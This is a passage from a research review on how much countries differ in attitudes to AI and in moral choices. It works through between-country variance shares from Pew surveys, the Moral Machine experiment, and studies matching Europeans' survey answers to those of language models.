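| AI in general | More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 25 | Canada 9%, Israel 29% | 1.5% |
| AI in general | Equally concerned and excited | 25 | Israel 34%, South Korea 61% | 1.8% |
| AI in general | More concerned than excited | 25 | South Korea 16%, US and Italy 50% | 4.0% |
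| AI in general | AI has mostly been good for society | 20 | France 43.4%, India 84.5% | 6.6% |
| AI in general | Has heard or read a lot about AI | 25 | Kenya 12%, Japan 53% | 7.3% |
| Rules for AI | How appropriate six military uses are | 9 | Ratings from 1 to 7 | 4.8% |
| Rules for AI | Trusts the EU to regulate AI | 25 | Brazil 26%, Nigeria 72% | 5.7% |
| Rules for AI | Trusts own country to regulate AI | 25 | Greece 22%, India 89% | 8.5% |
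| Rules for AI | Trusts the US to regulate AI | 25 | France 21%, Nigeria 79% | 9.5% |
| Rules for AI | Trusts China to regulate AI | 25 | Japan 7%, Nigeria 79% | 14.4% |

Even on the question with the largest between-country share, knowing a stranger's country helps only a little in guessing their answer. Suppose you meet someone who is equally likely to come from any of the 25 countries. If you guess that they don't trust China to regulate AI, you will be right 69% of the time. Knowing their country raises this to 74%, because you would guess the opposite for people from Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. On whether AI has been good for society, knowing the country raises your accuracy only from 64% to 65%. France is the only one of the 20 places where most people said AI had been bad for society.

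### One share step by step

To calculate the share for "more concerned than excited", start with the average of the 25 country percentages, which is 34.7%. Then take each country's distance from this average and square it. The United States is 15.3 points above the average, which gives 0.153² = 0.0235, and South Korea is 18.7 points below it, which gives 0.187² = 0.0349. The average of all 25 squared distances is 0.0091. The share is therefore

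F = 0.0091 / (0.347 × 0.653) = 0.0091 / 0.2265 ≈ 4.0%

This calculation counts every country equally and treats people who didn't answer as not having chosen "more concerned". Pew interviewed about 1,200 people in a typical country, so chance differences add only about 0.1 percentage points to the between-country share.

Rice and Wu published both the percentages and an ICC, so their data allow a check on the method. The percentages alone give a between-country share of 6.2%, close to their ICC of 6.6%.

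### Attitudes to AI in general

Rice and Wu used answers from 32,330 adults, whom Pew surveyed between December 2019 and March 2020. Pew asked whether the development of AI had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society. Of those who chose one or the other, 65% said good. Most of the places with the highest shares saying good were in Asia, with India, Singapore, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all above 75%.

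Country was the single strongest predictor of people's answers, but Rice and Wu found that personal traits together explained nearly twice as much. The most predictive traits were whether people thought science had been good for society, how much they trusted institutions such as the government and the news media, and whether they were men or women. All the predictors together, including country, explained only about 14% of the variance, so most of the disagreement was between people who lived in the same country and were similar on every trait in the model. People gave these answers more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when few had talked to a capable chatbot.

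In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) examined how far people's general outlook on life explains what they think of AI. They used provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, covering 40,960 people in 24 countries. Among people who gave an opinion on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57% said good.

Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their answers about AI. The proportion who thought AI was good for humanity ranged from 49% among "religious social traditionalists" to 62% among "secular private-choice individualists". But only 0.7% of the variance in opinions about AI was between the 11 groups. Every group was either almost evenly split or had a large minority who disagreed with the majority.

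The 0.7% understates how much values matter, because each group combines answers to more than 200 questions, many of which have little to do with AI, and this loses a lot of detail. When Flanders and Nungsari trained a program on the separate answers instead, it did much better. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, it could tell which was which 77% of the time. The most useful question was whether science and technology make the world better.

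They also sorted the countries themselves into three groups by their people's values:

| Group | Examples | AI is good for humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Religious-traditional (4 countries) | Egypt, Indonesia | 65.7% |
| Secular (10 countries) | Japan, Sweden, United States | 61.0% |
| Mixed (10 countries) | Kenya, Malaysia, Peru | 57.3% |

If each country counts equally, the differences between these three groups make up only about 0.4% of the variance. The share for all 24 countries must be higher, because countries in the same group also differ. The figure for the religious-traditional group may be a little misleading, since many people in Egypt and Indonesia had never heard of AI and so gave no opinion.

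The between-country share measures only how far apart countries' averages are, so it can miss differences in the reasons behind people's views. Flanders and Nungsari found that people in the secular countries who were more optimistic about science were much more likely to think AI was good, but they found no clear link in the religious-traditional countries. When they trained the program on 23 countries and tested it on the one they had left out, its accuracy fell to 65% on average. In all four religious-traditional countries it was below 55%, little better than a coin flip. The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and the 11 groups of people changed considerably when the researchers varied their method, although the share between groups stayed at about 1% or less.

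Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They published a two-page profile of each country, covering trust in AI, its perceived benefits and risks, worries about AI-generated misinformation, and how employees use AI at work. Researchers could apply the same formula to these results, but most of the between-country shares would again describe attitudes to AI in general.

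### Rules for using AI

Questions about what AI should be allowed to do are somewhat closer to questions about chatbot behavior. Jungherr and colleagues asked people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI, from analyzing satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. In every country, people rated the lethal uses as less appropriate than the others on average, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. The gap between lethal and other uses was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. People in different countries largely agreed on which uses were worst, and differed more in how acceptable they found military AI overall.

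The between-country share of 4.8% comes from a model that includes no personal traits. When Jungherr and colleagues added people's attitudes, age, gender and education, the variance between countries fell by 48%. For example, suppose that in two countries, people who think AI is useful rate military AI at 5.5 on average and everyone else rates it at 4.5. If 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B think AI is useful, the averages are 5.2 and 4.8. This gap comes entirely from the different shares of people who think AI is useful, so it disappears once the model compares people with the same attitude.

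In the real data, about half of the country variance disappeared in this way. Variance is based on squared distances, so the typical distance between a country's average and the overall average shrank by less than half, from about 0.28 to 0.20 points on the seven-point scale. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that countries differ partly because they have different shares of people who are optimistic about AI or hawkish about military force, rather than because each nation thinks about military AI in its own way.

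Nationality may still account for some of the 48% of the difference that the model attributes to personal attitudes. People may be optimistic about AI because of their country's schools, news or government, and the model would count this influence as a personal attitude. The strongest predictor was also very similar to support for military AI itself. Each additional point on a scale of how much people think AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support for military AI. If Chinese people support military AI because they like AI, the model still doesn't explain why they like it more than Germans do.

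The fall was smaller in Rice and Wu's study, which used more general predictors such as religiousness and trust in institutions. Country explained about 7% of the variance in opinions on AI before they added these predictors, and 5% afterwards.

Some of the 4.8% may also come from differences in how people in each country understood the questions. Jungherr and colleagues tested for measurement invariance and found that country averages are comparable only if lethal and non-lethal uses get separate scores, but the ICC uses a single score for all six uses.

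Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, studied which principles users want AI systems to follow. In a choice experiment, 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia chose between products with different features, so they couldn't approve of everything. Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and less about sustainability and solidarity. Priorities differed between countries, and also between medical, financial and educational uses of AI.

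Carroll and colleagues also found large differences between individuals. The largest of four groups, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility. A country's average would combine these people with others who care a great deal about privacy or fairness, so a developer who looked only at the average might think everyone cares a little.

### What chatbots should say and do

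Someone excited about AI may give every chatbot reply a higher score than someone worried about it, yet both may like the same reply best. The shares in the table could therefore be much higher or lower than the share for chatbot replies.

The most direct evidence is the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, who found that preferences between religious and secular replies varied in much the same way in all five countries. This suggests that the between-country share is small for those prompts.

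The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues cover some chatbot behavior that other surveys leave out, such as companionship. According to Agnew, the project surveys people from more than 70 countries every two months. More than one in ten respondents said they use AI for emotional support every day. Nearly one in five found romantic relationships with AI acceptable, and more than one in ten would consider one themselves if AI became advanced enough.

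These percentages combine all countries, so they don't show how far countries disagree, but we can work out how far apart countries would have to be to produce a given between-country share. If 20% of people overall accept romance with an AI, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. To match the 14% between-country share for trust in China, acceptance could be 5% in half of the countries and 35% in the other half. If acceptance were 15% in one half and 25% in the other, the share would be under 2%.

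Agnew compares cultures on whether an AI has ever seemed truly conscious or understanding. She gives a cultural divergence score of 0.327 for people who said no and 0.239 for people who said yes, and suggests that the experience of AI consciousness may be more universal than skepticism about it. But these scores aren't between-country shares, which would be the same for both answers to a yes-or-no question because every additional yes in a country means one fewer no.

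Researchers who calculate shares from a round of Global Dialogues also need to correct for small samples. With about 15 people per country, chance alone would produce a share of about 7%, more than the real share for several questions in the table. Combining rounds would help only for questions the project repeats.

### Why some questions divide countries more than others

A middle option can hide differences between countries. In Pew's survey, 42% of people in the median country said they were equally concerned and excited. Leaving out everyone who gave that answer raises the between-country share from 4.0% to 6.1%, close to the 6.2% from Rice and Wu's percentages, which also come from a choice between two answers. Part of the difference between 4% and 6% in the table may therefore be due to the answer options rather than the topic. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* likewise found that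 the importance of country depended on whether a survey asked about broad opinions or basic values.

Near-universal agreement can also leave little disagreement to measure. If 99% of people in one country and 97% in another want a chatbot to be accurate, the between-country share is only about 0.5%. But people who agree that accuracy is good may disagree on whether a chatbot should correct a user's religious claim. Asking them to choose between two replies might reveal that disagreement, which a question about accuracy in the abstract wouldn't.

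**Economic position.** Across Pew's 25 countries, people in richer countries were more likely to have heard a lot about AI. The correlation between income per person and the proportion who had heard a lot was 0.81. Squaring this gives 0.66, so income can account for about two thirds of the between-country variance, or roughly 5% of the total variance.

Income explains much less of how people feel about AI. Among rich countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Among poorer countries, 48% of Brazilians were, compared with 19% of Indians. A quarter of Indians gave no answer, which may be why both concern and excitement look low there.

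**National politics.** Pew asked about trust in the EU, the United States and China with the same wording and answer options, so differences in the between-country share can't come from the phrasing. The share was 5.7% for the EU and 14.4% for China. Leaving out everyone who was unsure or didn't answer raises these to 6.6% and 18.1%, so uncertainty doesn't explain the gap either.

Pew's selection of countries explains the gap. Majorities in Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa trusted China to regulate AI, while majorities in every other country either distrusted it or didn't express trust. Without those four countries, the between-country share for China drops to 5.0%, slightly below the 5.4% for the EU. A study of only rich countries would have missed most of the disagreement between countries about China.

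These answers probably depend more on what people think of China than on what they think of AI. In Turkey, 55% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavorable view. Politics also divides people within countries. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 15% on the left did.

The 8.5% share for trust in one's own country is also harder to interpret because the question is about a different government in each place. Greeks might trust the Indian government as much as Indians do if they lived under it. The share therefore partly measures differences between governments rather than between the people who judge them.

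Foreign policy played a smaller role in attitudes to military AI. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more likely to support military AI, but going from one end of the seven-point trust scale to the other changed support by only about 0.3 points.

If national politics explains the largest between-country shares, chatbot replies about a foreign government or a territorial dispute might divide countries more than replies about cooking or grammar. This is plausible, but none of these surveys tested it on actual replies.

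**Religion and sexuality.** Surveys on AI in general give little support for the idea that countries disagree more about religion than about a chatbot's tone or accuracy, though one might expect more disagreement about both religion and sex. Rice and Wu found that more religious people were slightly less positive about AI, but religiousness explained only about 0.4% of the variance. In Flanders and Nungsari's data, the religious-traditional countries were the most positive about AI, although the least positive of the 11 groups was also religious.

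People can have similar views of AI as a technology and still want different answers to a question about premarital sex. Agnew suggests that religion may be one reason for the gap between Arabic-speaking regions and Southern Europe on AI consciousness. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, countries differed little over religious and secular replies, but that result may not apply to prompts more sensitive than everyday requests.

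A fair test would show the same people in each country several kinds of prompts, including some about religion or sex and some where the replies differ only in tone or in how openly they express uncertainty. The replies would need to differ by about the same amount on every topic. Otherwise, a sharp contrast between a devout reply and an atheist one could produce a larger between-country share than a slight difference in friendliness, even if people care just as much about tone.

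## Country clusters and individual variation in the Moral Machine experiment

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is one of the largest studies of moral disagreement between countries. It used data from a website about self-driving cars to sort 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The clusters reflect real patterns in countries' averages, but the differences between those averages are small compared with the variation in choices within each country.

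### How the experiment worked

The Moral Machine website opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

A session consists of 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 include two about each of these contrasts:

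- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- younger or older people
- women or men
- fit or overweight people
- people of higher or lower social status

The website also randomly varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine attributes in total.

To measure the influence of each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated its average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is

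AMCE = P(spared if younger) − P(spared if older)

The website sets the other attributes at random, so they are about equally common on both sides and don't distort the comparison. The researchers used weights to correct for some traffic signals being shown more often than others.

The AMCE for age was 0.49. One group always survives and the other always dies, so their survival probabilities add up to 1, and people spared the younger group in (1 + 0.49)/2, or about 75%, of these dilemmas. People also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and more characters over fewer. The AMCE for staying on course was only 0.06, which means people chose it 53% of the time.

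### From country averages to clusters

Awad and colleagues formed the clusters in four steps:

1. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. The largest national sample had 448,125.
2. They standardized each AMCE by subtracting the average across countries and dividing by the standard deviation across countries. A score of 1 means that a country is one standard deviation above the average country.
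3. They calculated the distance between every two countries by squaring the differences between their nine scores, adding up the squares and taking the square root.
4. They treated each country as a cluster of its own and then repeatedly merged two clusters, each time choosing the pair that increased the variance within clusters the least. This is called Ward's method.

The result is a tree in which similar countries share a branch, and the three largest branches are the clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

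Ward's method always produces a tree, whether or not countries fall into natural clusters, and the number of clusters depends on where researchers cut it. To check that the clusters were meaningful, Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with nine cultural regions from a map based on the World Values Survey. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their cluster, far more than when the researchers assigned countries to clusters at random. But the match was loose. For example, the cluster that contains the United States and the United Kingdom also contains Vietnam and Tunisia.

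People in the Eastern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status, and people in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and fit people. People in the Western cluster had a stronger preference for letting the car stay on course. In all three clusters, people had about the same weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the same moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally.

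### How large the differences are

Standardized scores don't show how large the differences between countries are, but charts in Awad and colleagues' supplement show the approximate range of each AMCE. The table below converts these ranges into percentages of choices. The last column gives the between-country share if half of the countries were at each end of the range, which would maximize the variance between countries.

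| Preference | AMCE across countries | Choices in line with the preference | Between-country share with half the countries at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% | 5% |
| Higher over lower status | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% | 3% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% | 2% |
| More over fewer characters | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | 1% |
| Younger over older people | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% | 1% |
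| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63% to 73% | 1% |
| Fit over overweight people | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% | 1% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% | 1% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% | 0.2% |

The ranges are rough, but most countries are nearer the middle of each range than this calculation assumes. If countries were spread evenly over each range, the shares would be a third as large.

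These shares are low partly because no two dilemmas are quite alike, and differences between dilemmas add variance that doesn't reflect disagreement. If those differences made up half of the variance, differences between countries would explain twice as large a share of the disagreement about the same dilemma, but still at most about 10% for humans versus pets.

The project's website can make countries look much further apart than they are. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), the site rescales each preference so that the weakest of 117 countries gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. For sparing more characters, Japan scores 0.00 and the United States 0.68. Japan's score means that its preference was the weakest of the 117, not that its respondents didn't care how many people die. If the values before rescaling (AMCEs) run from about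 0.4 to 0.6, Japanese respondents spared the larger group about 70% of the time and Americans about 77%.

Country averages can correlate strongly with a cultural trait even when they differ little from each other. Across 87 countries, the correlation between individualism and sparing the larger group was 0.5, but the percentage of choices that spared the larger group varied by only about 10 points between the lowest and highest countries.

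### Why clusters don't show the between-country share

Country averages, like the World Values Survey's regional averages, leave out the differences between individuals, so clear clusters can appear even when almost all disagreement is within countries. Suppose that in two countries, 75% of choices spare the younger group. In one country, everybody spares the young in three quarters of the dilemmas. In the other, three quarters of people always spare the young and a quarter never do. Only the second country is deeply divided, but both have an AMCE of 0.5, so the clustering doesn't distinguish them.

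Standardizing then removes the size of the differences between countries as well. If 74%, 75% and 76% of choices spare the young in three equally large groups of countries, the between-country share is 0.04%. If the figures are 54%, 75% and 96%, the share is 16%. The standardized scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22 in both cases, so if the other attributes followed the same pattern, the clustering would produce the same tree.

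With 100,000 decisions per country, the typical chance error would be about 0.14 percentage points, so even groups one point apart would be easy to separate.

### What the data show about individuals

After a session, visitors could fill in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues analyzed responses from 492,921 people who did, to test whether age, education, gender, income, politics and religion predicted their choices. None of these traits had a large effect. Men were somewhat less inclined than women to spare female characters, and more religious people were somewhat more inclined to spare humans over pets. Awad and colleagues report these effects as 0.06% and 0.09%, but also describe all effects as "below 0.1", so the figures may be proportions, which would mean 6 and 9 percentage points.

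When Awad and colleagues split people by each trait in turn, both groups always leaned the same way. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women. The researchers concluded that individual variations are "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers".

However, this analysis covers only six traits. It shows that older and younger people make similar choices on average, as do conservatives and progressives, but people of the same age and politics can still disagree. About a quarter of all choices in the age dilemmas spared the older group, and the six traits do little to explain those choices.

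Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, studied individuals more directly. Their model describes each person by a set of weights, one for each of 18 features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. The value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of everyone it spares. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, the person swerves with probability

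P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

Suppose someone gives a child a weight of 1.0 and an elderly person a weight of 0.2, and swerving would save one child and kill one elderly person. U is then 0.8, and the probability of swerving is 69%. With three children and three elderly people, U is 2.4 and the probability rises to 92%.

Thirteen choices are too few to estimate 18 weights for each person separately. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that a person's weights are drawn from a bell curve around the average of their group:

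w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_i is the person's weights, w_g is the group's average weights, and Σ_g describes how much members' weights vary and which weights are correlated. If people who value babies also tend to value pregnant women, a person's choice about a baby helps the model predict their choice about a pregnant woman.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues used the first 13 choices made by each of 10,000 people. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight choices and predicted the other five. The model predicted these choices better than one that gives everybody the same weights, so the differences between individuals were consistent enough to predict. It also did better than a model that treats each person in isolation, so data from other people also improved the predictions.

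Everyone in this test belonged to a single group, so the result doesn't show how much nationality matters. But researchers could fit the model to many countries at once and calculate an intraclass correlation for each feature. This would be more informative than the shares in the table above, because the model separates people's lasting weights from the randomness of single choices. Some of that randomness probably arises because people find some dilemmas hard. Kim and colleagues found that 1,727 Americans took longest over the dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%.

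*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* takes a simpler approach, counting how often each of 51,122 people who answered all 13 dilemmas followed or broke the principles of several ethical theories. Researchers could calculate an intraclass correlation from these scores, but each score is very noisy because it rests on only a few choices.

### Who took part

The visitors who took the survey were mostly men, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues reply that these are the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to buy them first. They also reweighted the American sample to match the census on age, gender, income and education. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already weak, changed noticeably.

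The reweighting is reassuring about the American averages, but the researchers didn't repeat it for the other 129 countries. As with any post-stratification, volunteers may still differ from similar people who didn't take part. Like the English readers in OpenAI's study, young, educated men may be more alike around the world than whole populations are, which would hide differences between countries.

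Unequal sampling could also create differences between countries. People in countries with more economic inequality had a stronger preference for sparing higher-status characters. Awad and colleagues suggest that this may be because wealthier people are especially overrepresented in those samples. If so, part of the apparent difference between countries is a difference between rich and poor people.

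Representative samples would help to settle this. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies modeled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions. But the studies come from the United States and Denmark, both in the Western cluster, so they can't show whether the three clusters would reappear.

### Choices that nobody faces

Drivers hardly ever choose between two groups of people, and they never know for certain who will die. The website also leaves out the option many people might prefer, which is to stay in the lane and brake. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* cites a study in which participants wanted a self-driving car to do this by default, whether or not it led to the best outcome. Researchers can use realistic traffic simulations instead, as in *Goodness behind a wheel*.

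Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the certainty is unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the experiment manageable. They also argue that societies should agree on rules for such accidents in advance, however rare they are. These are fair reasons to ask the question, but they don't show that people would give the same answers if they could choose to brake.

The effects also depend on which dilemmas the website shows. Nearly all the dilemmas about age put younger people on one side and older people on the other. Awad and colleagues expect that the AMCE for age would be about half as large if half of these dilemmas had people of the same age on both sides. The differences between countries would also shrink, just as differences between countries in chatbot preferences shrink when few sets of replies contain a religious one.

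Critics also object to using the results as a guide to what cars should do. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) combines the choices of 1.3 million visitors into a system that can make such decisions automatically. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) replies that people's preferences are facts about them, and that adding up such facts doesn't show what is right. Awad and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They accept that policymakers may choose a rule like the one in Germany's official ethics rules for self-driving cars, which prohibit any distinction by age, even though the public strongly prefers to spare children. But they expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

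### The 42-country trolley study

The Moral Machine website also had a "Classic" mode with three versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about killing one person to save five from a runaway railroad car. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed responses from 70,000 people.

| Version | How a man can save the five | Average across countries who would do it |
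|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the car to a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it to a track that loops back, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge to stop it | 51% |

The order was the same in all 42 countries, but a smaller share of people accepted the sacrifice in China and Japan than in the United States. Awad and colleagues point out that comparing these countries exaggerates the gap between East and West, because the United States is among the most accepting Western countries and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones. Acceptance also varied widely within Asia. It was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, perhaps because an unpopular opinion harms them less there.

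People in a typical country split almost 50/50 on the footbridge dilemma. Even if a typical country were 10 percentage points from the overall average, differences between countries would account for only about 4% of the variation in answers. So countries can agree on which sacrifice is worst even when people within each country disagree about whether to make it.

Like the main experiment's sample, this one is not representative. Of about 20,000 people who filled in a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that, as far as they know, nobody had tried to collect such data from representative samples in 42 countries. They also cite an earlier survey with random samples of about 1,000 people, which found the same order for Switch and Loop in the United States, China and Russia, and less acceptance in China.

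The explanation for the shared order is less certain. Awad and colleagues attribute it to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* notes that they give no evidence for this, although a similar study in 45 countries had broadly consistent results. Another possible explanation is that cultures have similar norms against pushing people off bridges.

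### What carries over to chatbots

The Moral Machine's experimental design would work well for chatbot replies. Researchers could randomly vary whether a reply mentions faith, how long it is and how openly it disagrees with the user, then calculate the AMCE of each feature in each country. People in every country would see the same mix of replies, which would avoid PRISM's problem of people asking about different topics. A model like the one by Kim and colleagues could then use a handful of choices from each user to estimate what that user wants, and also estimate how much of the variation is between countries.

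Knowing whether someone would sacrifice a pedestrian is little help in predicting how they want a chatbot to comfort a grieving person, so the experiment's results, including the small shares in the table, aren't estimates for chatbot replies.

Researchers have also given the dilemmas to the language models underlying chatbots. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured how far they were from the human averages. A model closer to the human average can still agree with fewer human choices. A model that always spares the young has an AMCE of 1, far from the human 0.49, but agrees with about 75% of human choices. A model that spares the young at random 75% of the time matches the human average almost perfectly but agrees with only about 62% of choices.

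*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) tested models in several languages and linked each language to countries and their clusters. But countries that share a language can be in different clusters. Spain is in the Western cluster, for example, while most Spanish-speaking countries are in the Southern one.

Disagreement within a country also has different consequences for cars and chatbots. A self-driving car can kill people who had no say in its settings, so people who share a road need common rules even if they disagree. Most chatbot replies mainly affect the person who asked, so two neighbors who want different replies can often both get them.

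## Testing nationality against age, education, religion and other traits

Countries' averages can differ simply because countries contain different mixes of people. To find out what nationality adds, researchers can predict each person's answer from country alone, from personal traits alone, and from both together. They then compare the predictions by R², the share of the variance that a set of predictions explains:

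R² = 1 − Σ(y_i − ŷ_i)² / Σ(y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is person i's answer, ŷ_i is the predicted answer and ȳ is the overall average. With country as the only predictor, the best prediction for each person is their country's average, so in a large sample R² roughly equals the between-country share.

Researchers need to test the predictions on people they left out when fitting the model, because a model with many traits also picks up chance patterns. In a sample of 500 people, 50 meaningless traits would appear to explain about 10% of the variance, but they would worsen predictions for other people. A common solution is to split the sample into ten parts, fit the model on nine, predict the tenth, and repeat until each part has been predicted once.

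The table below shows how to read the results. The first column uses the earlier example in which 70% of younger people and 30% of older people say yes in both countries, but country A has more young people. In the second column, both countries have the same mix of ages, and people in country A are 20 points more likely to say yes at every age.

| | Countries differ only in their age mix | Countries differ at every age |
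|---|---|---|
| Country alone explains | 4% | 4% |
| Age alone explains | 16% | 16% |
| Both together explain | 16% | 20% |
| Only country can explain (both − age) | 0% | 4% |
| Only age can explain (both − country) | 12% | 16% |
| Either can explain (country + age − both) | 4% | 0% |
| Neither explains | 84% | 80% |

Country alone explains 4% in both cases, so researchers need the combined prediction to tell the cases apart. The overlap, which either predictor can explain, doesn't show which one is the cause, because a person's traits can depend on their country.

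### How closely Europeans' answers match those of language models

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie made all three predictions for 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, using data from the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey. The 15 traits included gender, education, income, occupation, religion, generation and political interest, but not political party.

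The researchers put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times and used the model's most common answer. A person's alignment score for one question is

1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's) / (number of answer options)

If the person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score for each model is the average over the questions that all the models answered.

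Country alone explained 7.3% of the variance in these scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% for the other eight models. For every model, country explained about as much of the variance as all 15 traits together, or more.

Country and traits together explained from 27.8% of the variation for DeepSeek V4 to 42.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Since country alone explained at most 22% for Opus 4.7, the traits must have added at least 20 percentage points. On these figures, country and traits can hardly overlap in what they explain for that model. This is surprising, because guesses based on the same traits correctly identified which of the 30 countries a person lived in 35% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guesses.

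Wightman and colleagues also tested whether countries differ because their populations have different mixes of traits. They reweighted each country's sample to match the mix in the whole survey, giving more weight to people whose traits are unusual for their country. If Swedes were closer to the models only because more of them are graduates, reweighting would remove the difference. The standard deviation of the country averages fell by less than 9% for nine models and by 15% for Mistral Large. The between-country variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, therefore fell by at most 28%.

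By contrast, in Jungherr and colleagues' study of military AI, adding personal characteristics removed about half of the variance between countries. But those characteristics included attitudes to AI, which are much closer to the opinions the researchers were trying to predict.

The comparison by Wightman and colleagues is somewhat biased towards country. They knew where everyone lived, but data on income or time spent online was missing for more than a fifth of people. Reweighting also left some differences in religious denomination. The gap in average alignment between Sweden and Bulgaria, 0.090, was larger than the gap between groups for any other single trait, such as 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims or about 0.01 between women and men. However, the highest and lowest of 30 countries will usually be further apart than two genders, even if country and gender matter equally.

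The results depended heavily on the choice of questions. In one analysis, the researchers used only the survey's 21 questions on basic values, which describe a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and ask how similar the respondent is. Country then explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than the traits did. For Claude Opus 4.6, however, country still explained much more than the traits did.

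The full set also includes questions about adoption by same-sex couples, climate change and trust in the United Nations. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. A Swede and a Bulgarian may care equally about helping others but have grown up with very different public debates about gay rights.

A model that let the effect of one trait depend on another trait or on country predicted scores only slightly better than one that added the effects up. This suggests that being highly educated or religious changes a person's alignment in roughly the same way across Europe.

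These results measure how close people's survey answers are to a model's, not which chatbot replies they prefer. Someone might prefer a chatbot that challenges their opinions to one that shares them. Two people can also disagree completely and have the same alignment score. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 both score 0.6. Mistral Large often chose the middle of the scale, so its scores partly measure how extreme people's answers are.

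### A low country share doesn't show that traits matter more

Researchers sometimes conclude from a low intraclass correlation (ICC) that personal traits must explain most of the variation. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a study of people's views on using chatbots for emotional support, predicts these views from demographic traits and includes a random effect for country. The ICC was 4.2% for perceived benefits, 5.0% for use and 6.1% for trust. The paper cites these low values as evidence that demographics are the main reason people's views differ.

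But when a model includes demographic predictors, the ICC is country's share of the variance they leave unexplained, so it can be 5% whether demographics explain 1% of the total variance or 40%. The result does show that countries still differ after accounting for demographics, and that country explains only a small part of the remaining variance. To compare country with demographics, researchers would need the R² for demographics alone.

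The survey by Borah and colleagues on local customs points the other way. Participants' country was a statistically significant predictor of their answers, but their age and gender weren't. With only 200 participants, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect of age or gender. Statistical significance also doesn't show how much of the disagreement is explained by country.

### Judgments of whether a chatbot is safe

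Some older studies deal more directly with how people judge chatbot replies, although they measure judgments of safety rather than preference. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues analyzed, which were of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The chatbot predates ChatGPT, and current ones would probably respond differently to many of the provocations.

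| | US and India | US only |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
| Raters | 173 | 104, after removing 19 for poor-quality work |
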